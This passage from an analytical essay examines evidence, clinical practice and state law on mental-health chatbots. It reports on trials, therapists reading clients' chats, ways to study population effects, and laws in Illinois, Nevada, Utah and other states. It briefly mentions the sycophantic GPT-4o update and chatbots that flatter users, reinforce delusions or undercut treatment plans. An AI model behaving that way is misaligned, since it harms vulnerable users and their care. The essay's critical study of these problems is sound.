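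A newer meta-analysis covers 20 trials of generative AI alone. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, reports an average effect on depression of 0.21 and no significant effect on anxiety. Under a stricter statistical method, the effect on depression was indistinguishable from zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias. These results do not clearly show that generative chatbots outperform older ones. Therabot's effects are well above the average, possibly because it is a better product, because its participants were more ill and had more room to improve, or because a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat.

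The measured benefit of a chatbot seems to depend on what it is compared with. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials with university students, found improvements of about 0.4 in depression and anxiety over groups that received little or nothing. Two comparisons with another conversational program showed no reliable gain, but two are too few to rule one out.

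Two trials published in 2026 used more demanding comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot for three weeks. Both chatbot groups were supposed to complete nine sessions, and the ChatGPT group was told only to talk about whatever was bothering them. Depression scores fell 2.67 points more with ChatMind than with no chatbot, and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences are smaller than the roughly 3.3 points that patients are likely to notice. Neither chatbot significantly improved anxiety or well-being.

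ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure. This supports Eliot's suspicion that the label "informational" is a poor guide to how a general-purpose chatbot affects its users. However, the trial was too small to show that the two are equally good, and a moderate advantage for either would fit the data. Only 39% of the ChatMind group finished all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The participants were also not in psychiatric treatment, so the trial cannot show that ChatGPT would help people as ill as Therabot's participants.

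Gallagher (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit*, reports a longer trial of Rosie, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and infants. The 400 participants got either Rosie or a monthly children's book club. After 12 months, the groups' depression scores differed by 0.23 points and their anxiety scores by 0.10, neither significantly. But half the participants started with a depression score of 3 or less, so their scores could not have fallen by six points, and Rosie was not built as therapy. The trial is good evidence against expecting a health chatbot to improve the mood of people who are mostly well, but it has little bearing on the treatment of depression.

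### The therapist-AI-client triad

Eliot expects therapists to bring AI into their work with clients as a third participant, an arrangement he calls the therapist-AI-client triad. In the Forbes article *Therapists That Embrace AI As A Clinical Tool With Their Clients*, from 27 February 2026, he distinguishes this open arrangement from two hidden ones, in which clients consult a chatbot without telling their therapist, or therapists consult one about a client without involving the client.

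In the open version, the therapist chooses the AI, ideally after asking what the client prefers, and arranges access. The client uses it between sessions, and the therapist reviews their conversations and takes them into account at the next session. Eliot warns against telling a client to try ChatGPT without following up, because the therapist and the chatbot would then be bound to contradict each other.

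How often that happens depends largely on what information the AI has. A chatbot that receives only the client's messages has no access to the treatment plan. For example, a therapist might ask a woman who constantly fears that she is seriously ill to stop seeking reassurance. At two in the morning she describes a headache to the chatbot, which tells her that it is probably nothing. The answer is accurate and sympathetic, but it reinforces the habit that the therapy is meant to break. The therapist could prevent this by giving the AI suitable instructions, but that would mean sharing some of the client's clinical details with another company.

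Checking takes time as well. If each of a therapist's 25 clients wrote as much as the average Therabot user, she would have 6,500 messages to read over about two months, plus the chatbot's replies. Dartmouth had a research team for this, but a therapist in private practice would have to read a sample, rely on software to pick out the worrying passages, or charge for the hours.

### Reading a client's chats

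Some clients already bring printed AI chats to their sessions. In *The Right Way For Therapists To Clinically Analyze AI Chats* (Forbes, 16 January 2026), Eliot advises therapists to get written permission, read the chats before the session and keep them from dominating it. He also advises them to ask whether a transcript is genuine and complete, and to treat it like a dream journal, since a client who expected the therapist to read it may have written partly for the therapist.

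Eliot suggests that therapists look separately at the client's prompts, the AI's responses and the interaction between them. Suppose a man writes that his wife ignores him and asks whether she is a narcissist. His prompts show that he already had a label in mind. The chatbot may first reply that nobody can diagnose a person from one side of a story. If both he and the chatbot are treating the label as fact by the tenth exchange, the therapist will see the problem only by following how the conversation developed. This is a sensible way to read a transcript, though Eliot offers no evidence that clients do better when therapists use it.

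Eliot accepts that therapists may use AI to sort through long transcripts, but he warns that it can make mistakes, expose confidential material and lead therapists to rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. A therapist who agrees to read a client's chats should tell the client when she will read them. Otherwise, the client may assume she has already seen a suicidal message he wrote three nights ago.

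In *Therapists Are Being Confronted By Clients Flaunting Mental Health Answers From AI* (Forbes, 9 December 2025), Eliot describes clients who check up on their therapists by asking AI to comment on what the therapists have told them. A therapist who disagrees with the chatbot can seem to be protecting her fees, while one who agrees may have to explain why she is worth paying. Eliot also sees benefits, since a client who has spent hours on their problems before the first session is probably serious about therapy.

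Eliot advises therapists against banning talk of chatbots, because clients would keep using them in secret and present the chatbot's ideas as their own or a friend's. He quotes Kumara Raja Sundar, a physician who wrote in JAMA about patients who arrive with AI answers and urged doctors to meet them "with recognition, not resistance". A therapist can acknowledge a client's chatbot use without approving of it, but Eliot warns that the client may take one kind remark about a chatbot's answer as permission to rely on it.

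### AI in group chats

OpenAI announced group chats in ChatGPT in November 2025, which made it easier for a therapist, a client and an AI to share one conversation. In his Forbes article *Latest AI Group Chat Features Like Those In ChatGPT* (1 December 2025), Eliot describes four levels of AI participation. The therapist can switch the AI off, let it follow silently, let it speak under set conditions or let it join in freely. The AI might explain what PTSD means, translate a phrase or suggest words to a client who has fallen silent.

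The last of these is riskier than it looks, because a silence can tell a therapist that she has reached something painful, and a client who accepts the AI's wording may describe a feeling he does not have. Eliot mentions other problems, including interruptions, false statements that the therapist must correct, the gradual loss of her skills, and weak confidentiality on general-purpose products. OpenAI keeps a user's personal ChatGPT memory out of group chats, which protects the client's privacy but also means that the AI in the session does not draw on what he told it in private.

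A week later, in Forbes' *Group Therapy Goes Widespread By Using AI-Enabled Group Chats*, Eliot considered AI-led groups with no human therapist. He prefers to have a human present but sees a case for AI-led groups for people who cannot find or afford a therapist. He quotes a medical overview by Malhotra, Mars and Baker, who write that group therapy works about as well as individual therapy. Their evidence concerns groups with professional leaders, who manage conflicts and keep the group safe. They also warn that people in acute distress are unlikely to tolerate the format. An AI that accepts whoever logs in may not screen such people out, and one bad reply reaches everyone in the group at once. Eliot cites no trial of an AI-led group.

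### Will therapists who use AI outlast the rest?

Eliot predicts that therapists who use AI as a clinical tool with their clients will "outdo and outlast" those who don't. He calls this "a true statement" but gives no data for it. He illustrates it with the joke in which two people meet a bear and one puts on shoes because he only has to outrun the other. He thinks clients will come to expect AI in therapy and leave therapists who reject it.

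At present there is a shortage of therapists, whereas the joke assumes a shortage of clients. Jacobson puts the ratio in the United States at 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. A competent therapist who refuses to use AI can probably fill her practice for years, and some clients may choose her because no software company will hold a record of their sessions. The forecast becomes more plausible if chatbots take over many of the milder cases, or if insurers start to pay more for therapy that includes AI.

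"Outdo" is a claim about results, and some indirect evidence supports it. Kuta and colleagues cite earlier research in which apps that supported patients between sessions improved the usual treatment for depression and anxiety, but that research covered mental health apps in general. To test the triad itself, researchers could randomly assign the same therapists' clients to therapy with or without a supervised chatbot, then compare their symptoms and how many stay in treatment.

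Clinicians who build these tools want them to have a more limited role than Eliot's forecast might suggest. Heinz told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work in mental health without supervision, and Jacobson said that nothing replaces in-person care. In VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026), Heinz imagines a patient who leaves a session with an exposure exercise and has a chatbot to guide her through it. The task suits software that is available all day, but it requires good judgement about when to push her and when to stop. In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) reports that chatbots showed a lot of empathy in live sessions but did not consistently adapt their techniques to the individual.

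Eliot says other therapists, whom he doesn't name, consider AI outside their work, refuse to read chats and tell clients to stop using chatbots for mental health. He says they have their "heads in the sand", though he concedes that transcripts add work, call for extra skills and can disrupt a session. Their position on treatment is stronger than he allows. A therapist can reasonably decline to add a chatbot to her practice until someone has tested the combination, especially if her clients' words would pass through a company's servers, but refusing even to discuss the subject is much harder to defend.

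## The claim that society is running an uncontrolled experiment

Eliot ends several columns with the same warning. In *Vital Set Of Policy Recommendations For Stridently Dealing With AI* (Forbes, 11 December 2025), he calls the global spread of cheap AI guidance a "grandiose worldwide experiment" on society's mental health and writes that "we are all the guinea pigs in this wanton experiment". He repeats the passage almost word for word in his Forbes column of 27 February 2026 on therapists who embrace AI, and again in *Doing An Annual Mental Health Check-Up Via The Use Of AI Chatbots* (Forbes, 1 March 2026). In the two later columns he adds that AI has a "dual-use effect", meaning it can damage or strengthen mental health.

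Eliot calls the experiment "wanton", which implies blame. The claim that it is "uncontrolled" is easier to test. An uncontrolled experiment exposes many people to something new without a comparison group, agreed measures, consent or a rule for stopping.

Others have described the situation similarly. Afolabi, in *LLMs and a Budding Crisis in Mental Health*, calls it "an experiment unfolding in real time". In October 2026 the AI Psychological Research Coalition, a new network of academics, held its first conference at the University of North Carolina. Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said there that "we are in a public health emergency", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Her claim goes further than Eliot's, since an experiment may still turn out well. Hashad added that even the companies do not understand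 the psychological damage their products can cause, which supports the word "experiment" better than "emergency".

### How much of the description is true

About 900 million people use ChatGPT every week, but most conversations have nothing to do with mental health, so "all" of us are guinea pigs only in a loose sense. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped convene the conference, surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that more than half already used chatbots. In a typical classroom, two to four children said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child.

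Consent is harder to judge. Adults choose to use chatbots and can stop, but informed consent requires that they know what they are agreeing to. Eliot points out that most users assume their chats are private, although licence agreements usually let developers read the chats and train on them. Illinois's law on AI in therapy sets a useful standard by not counting acceptance of broad terms of use as consent. Very few chatbot users have agreed to anything more specific. Children would normally need a parent's permission to join a study, but Prinstein told NPR that his middle schoolers used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers".

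Society as a whole has no comparison group, because the many people who never use chatbots differ from users in age, income, loneliness and much else. AI companies do run controlled comparisons, called A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to different users. OpenAI ran one before it released the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but their approval was the wrong outcome to measure.

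Researchers have not agreed on the right one either. In a study led by Rachel Draelos, sixteen physicians marked 888 chatbot answers to medical questions and rated 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Nobody knows how many patients would have acted on those unsafe answers. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) also describes an August 2026 review in *npj Digital Medicine*. The review team found 119 papers on the mental health harms of LLM chatbots, sorted those harms into 22 types, and concluded that it was still unclear how often hallucination, bias and sycophancy occur or how they affect users.

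Eliot's description is therefore mostly accurate, except for the word "experiment". People run experiments to learn something, and nobody made chatbots widely available to find out how they would affect mental health.

### Why counting users cannot settle the question

News reports tend to cite either the number of users in distress or the share who say a chatbot helped them. For example, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* cites a study of American college students in which 63% of respondents said talking with LLM companions had reduced their loneliness or anxiety.

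Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot during a bad month. Two months later, 630 of them feel better and 50 are in crisis. The table also shows three ways the same people might have fared without the chatbot. All the figures are invented.

| | Feel better | In crisis |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, with the chatbot | 630 | 50 |
| Without it, if the chatbot helped | 500 | 80 |
| Without it, if it made no difference | 630 | 50 |
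| Without it, if it did harm | 700 | 30 |

All three explanations fit the observed figures exactly. The chatbot may have helped 130 more people feel better and prevented 30 crises, or it may have kept 70 people from recovering and caused 20 crises. Asking the 630 whether the chatbot helped would not show which explanation is correct, because many of them might have improved without it.

If generative AI is "dual-use," as Eliot says, a chatbot that makes no difference on average could have helped 100 people and harmed another 100. Even a well-run trial would miss this unless the researchers looked separately at the people most likely to be harmed, such as those with a history of psychosis.

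### Studies that could settle it

The most direct method is to randomise access. Researchers can pay a random half of a group to stay off ChatGPT, or offer a random half a free subscription. If the free subscription raises the share who use ChatGPT from 30% to 60%, only three people in ten change their behaviour, so the difference between the groups will be about three tenths of the effect on those who do.

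The size of such a trial depends on the outcome being measured. Suppose depression scores have a standard deviation of about six points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 6², or about 565 people in each group. Psychosis is much rarer. If 25 in 100,000 people normally develop it each year, a year-long trial would need roughly 94,000 people in each group to detect even a doubling. Researchers can therefore use trials to study effects on mood, but probably not to study AI psychosis.

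A few trials have tested the effects of access to chatbots. In the three-week comparison of ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT and no chatbot, depression fell somewhat more with either chatbot than without one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led them to use it more, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

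A cheaper method is to study a staggered release, comparing how mental health changes in places that get a product earlier and later. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) used the dates on which Facebook opened to different American colleges, and found that Facebook's arrival made students' mental health worse. The method works only if the early and late places would otherwise have had similar trends in mental health. It is too late to do this for ChatGPT, but a company could release a new memory or voice feature to regions in a random order and let outside researchers compare them.

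For rare illnesses, the practical choice is a long-term cohort study, in which researchers measure people's mental health before heavy chatbot use begins and then follow them for years. This shows whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first, though it can't rule out that something else, such as a divorce, led to both. Linking the study to usage logs would help, since people don't remember well how much they chat, but it would need the companies' cooperation and the users' permission.

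### Three objections

One objection is that people without chatbots are not safe either. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) partly attributes chatbots' popularity to loneliness, a shortage of providers, and a system that discourages providers from accepting insurance. Taking chatbots away would also be an untested intervention on millions of people. This is a good argument against withdrawing them until the trials are finished, but Eliot doesn't propose that. It doesn't weaken the case for measuring whether chatbots work, which matters more the more people depend on them for lack of alternatives.

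People have also used untested self-help, such as advice columns, for centuries, and the laws of Illinois and Nevada both exempt self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. Asking a chatbot a single question about sleep or exam nerves is comparable to using such materials. Months of nightly conversation are different, because a chatbot, unlike a book, can adapt to a user's delusion. A chatbot can also affect far more people at once. A bad self-help book misleads only its own readers, whereas a bad model update can change the advice that hundreds of millions of people get on the same day.

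AI companies could reply that they do monitor their systems. OpenAI worked with clinicians, published estimates of users in distress and withdrew the flattering update within days, so "wanton" is too strong. But the company chose its own measures and decided when to stop, whereas in a clinical trial an independent board usually decides when to stop. The Institute for Policy Studies' *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* argues that monitoring cannot be left to the companies alone, and their reply does little to answer that argument.

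### Using AI to measure a population's mental health

Eliot thinks LLMs could do some of the missing measurement. In the Forbes article *Generative AI And LLMs Are Valuable Psychometric Instruments*, from 24 November 2025, he contrasts ordinary surveys, which give everyone the same questions and boxes to tick, with an AI interviewer that could follow up on each answer and take in tone of voice and facial expression. He sees privacy obstacles to mining people's existing chats and prefers a separate "pulse check", in which the AI tells people at the outset that researchers will analyse their answers.

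Eliot takes his method from a JAMA Psychiatry paper that Galatzer-Levy, Tomasev, Chung and Williams published five days earlier. The paper proposes four stages for building such measures, and Eliot illustrates the stages with social anxiety.

1. The designers turn a vague concept into a task that a model can carry out. Eliot's version tells the model to find and grade signs that a person fears being judged and avoids company.
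2. They write prompts that lead the model to ask questions based on clinical theory. Eliot had ChatGPT interview him while he pretended to be socially anxious.
3. They validate the result. People could repeat the interview within a week to see whether their scores are stable, therapists could score the same transcripts independently, and specialists could review the prompts.
4. They check whether the measure works equally well for different groups, including people who tend to express themselves indirectly.

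Eliot's own trial shows why validation matters. He told ChatGPT he had felt nervous while talking to colleagues about his holiday. It asked what he was worried others might think of him, and he replied, "Now that I think about it, yes, I was." The question assumed the symptom the interview was supposed to detect, and he went along with it. Eliot offers the exchange as evidence of flexibility, but a trained interviewer would avoid such a leading question. Repeating the interview a week later would not expose the fault, because the same question could produce the same wrong answer again.

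Model updates create another problem. Suppose 10% of a population is ill, and the AI detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 15% of everyone else. It will report that 21.5% are ill. Researchers who know both error rates can correct this:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If a model detects 80% of people who are mentally ill, wrongly flags 15% of those who aren't, and reports that 21.5% of people are ill, the true share is (0.215 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15), or 10%. If an update then cuts false alarms to 10%, the reported share falls to 17%. Mental illness would seem to have dropped by a fifth with no change in anyone's health. Researchers would have to freeze the model or measure its errors again after every update. They would also have to measure errors separately for each group, since a model that misses worry in people who speak indirectly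 will make that group look healthier than it is.

Recordings of faces and voices also reveal far more about people than questionnaire answers do, and people who distrust AI may refuse to take part, which would skew the sample. Even a perfect measure would only measure the outcome. To learn how chatbots affect mental health, researchers would still need the comparison groups described above, and probably an interviewer that is not a chatbot as a check.

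### What three states require

In 2025, Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed the first American laws on AI for mental health. Eliot mentions all three in his column of 24 November, yet on 11 December he writes in Forbes that policy on the subject is "either non-existent or floating in the air". That description fits federal policy much better than policy in these states.

| State | In force | Main rule | Does it reach general-purpose chatbots? | Maximum penalty per violation |
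|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with or without AI | Unclear | $10,000 |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI "specifically programmed" to give professional care, and no claims that an AI can give it | Mostly not | $15,000 |
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal, with rules on disclosure, data and advertising | Possibly | $2,500 |

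The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. ChatGPT might fall under that definition, but OpenAI could invoke the exemption for self-help materials that are not presented as therapy. The act is much clearer about therapists. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded or transcribed session. The act forbids them to let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions or "detect emotions or mental states". A therapist in Illinois who assigned a client a chatbot between sessions and reviewed the chats, as Eliot recommends, would very probably break the law.

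Nevada is equally strict with therapists, who may not use AI in giving care directly to a patient. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) also bars public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's mental health work. It requires the state to publish recommended practices for people who seek help from AI, which may cover when to see a professional. The bill's phrase "specifically programmed" excludes a chatbot that learned to give advice from its general training. The rule on claims applies to any AI provider, but if a chatbot spontaneously calls itself a therapist, the state would have to show that the company knowingly caused it to.

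The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) takes a different approach. It defines a mental health chatbot as one that holds conversations like those with a therapist, and that either is presented by its supplier as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or is something "a reasonable person would believe" can do so. That second test could cover ChatGPT, depending on how OpenAI describes it and how people use it. Such a chatbot must disclose that it is AI before a user's first use, after seven days away and whenever the user asks. Its supplier may not sell what users type or use it to target advertisements, practices Eliot warned about in his column on monetisation.

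The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), the bill that created these rules, also gives suppliers a legal defence against certain charges of unlawful professional practice if they file a safety policy with the state and follow it. To qualify, they must involve licensed therapists, test the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, and put users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. The tests must aim to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. Of the three laws, Utah's comes closest to requiring evidence, but filing is optional and the law does not require a trial.

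### New laws in 2026

Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont restricted AI therapy in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada (Ruder, 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). Counting Tennessee is generous, because its law only forbids advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional (Moen, 2026, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*). Maine's law took effect on 29 July and Colorado's on 12 August (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*). Vermont's law allows AI services in studies that a review board has approved (DHInsights, 2026), so researchers there can still test AI therapy under the controls that Eliot says are missing.

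A larger group of laws covers "companion" chatbots, which hold continuing, humanlike conversations. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve states with such laws, which are already in force in New York, California and Hawaii and due to take effect in the other nine in 2027. The laws commonly require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a procedure for users in crisis. They may reach general-purpose chatbots more often than the therapy bans do, but coverage varies by state. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that exempts some of their key products.

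The newest rules concern children. In September, California required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. On 28 October, New York's governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, effective 1 January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An independent audit is a control of the kind Eliot wants, but it examines the product and does not show how children fare.

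Congress has passed no equivalent law, and President Trump has warned states against regulating AI. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and its advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. For that meeting, the agency defined the devices as products "intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat, or prevent a psychiatric condition". Eliot expects companies to avoid such definitions by calling their apps "well-being" or "wellness" products.

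Eliot endorses most of a set of proposals that researchers from Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and Carnegie Mellon sent to the FDA. The researchers want tests designed with clinicians, technical access for outside testers, mandatory safety reports, a trusted independent evaluator, and designs that discourage sycophancy and one-sided emotional attachment. They also want companies to designate which products are for therapy. Eliot calls this the most controversial idea and imagines ChatGPT passing any user who raises a mental health problem to a "ChatGPT-MH". The proposals would make the models easier to inspect, but none would provide a comparison group of people.

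### Whether bans push use out of sight

Critics argue that bans remove the wrong products. After Illinois passed its law, the therapy app Ash blocked users there and urged them to write to their legislators. Its message, quoted in Newsday, said the law shut out therapy apps but left "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm". If Ash's users switched to ChatGPT, they would be using a product that the state may not be able to regulate, and a therapist would be less likely to hear about their conversations. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* adds that a ban could deny people safe and effective treatment.

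The argument is plausible, especially since Illinois and Nevada leave general-purpose chatbots largely or possibly untouched. But Ash's maker has a commercial interest in making it and launched the app without a randomised trial, so the benefit its users lost was also unproven. Neither law punishes users, so they have no legal reason to hide what they do. The bans would also still serve a purpose if users moved to ChatGPT, because a state can forbid false claims that a bot is licensed even if it can't stop anyone from asking ChatGPT for advice. Jared Moore, who led the study of inappropriate chatbot replies, told the Daily Herald that people should not be able to find a "licensed" therapy bot in ChatGPT's store.

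Researchers could measure whether the bans displaced users. They could survey people in Illinois and in neighbouring states without a ban about which chatbots they consult and whether they tell a therapist, then compare how the answers in each state have changed since before August 2025. Measuring the effect on people's health would be harder, because a law that leaves ChatGPT available changes only a small part of what they use.
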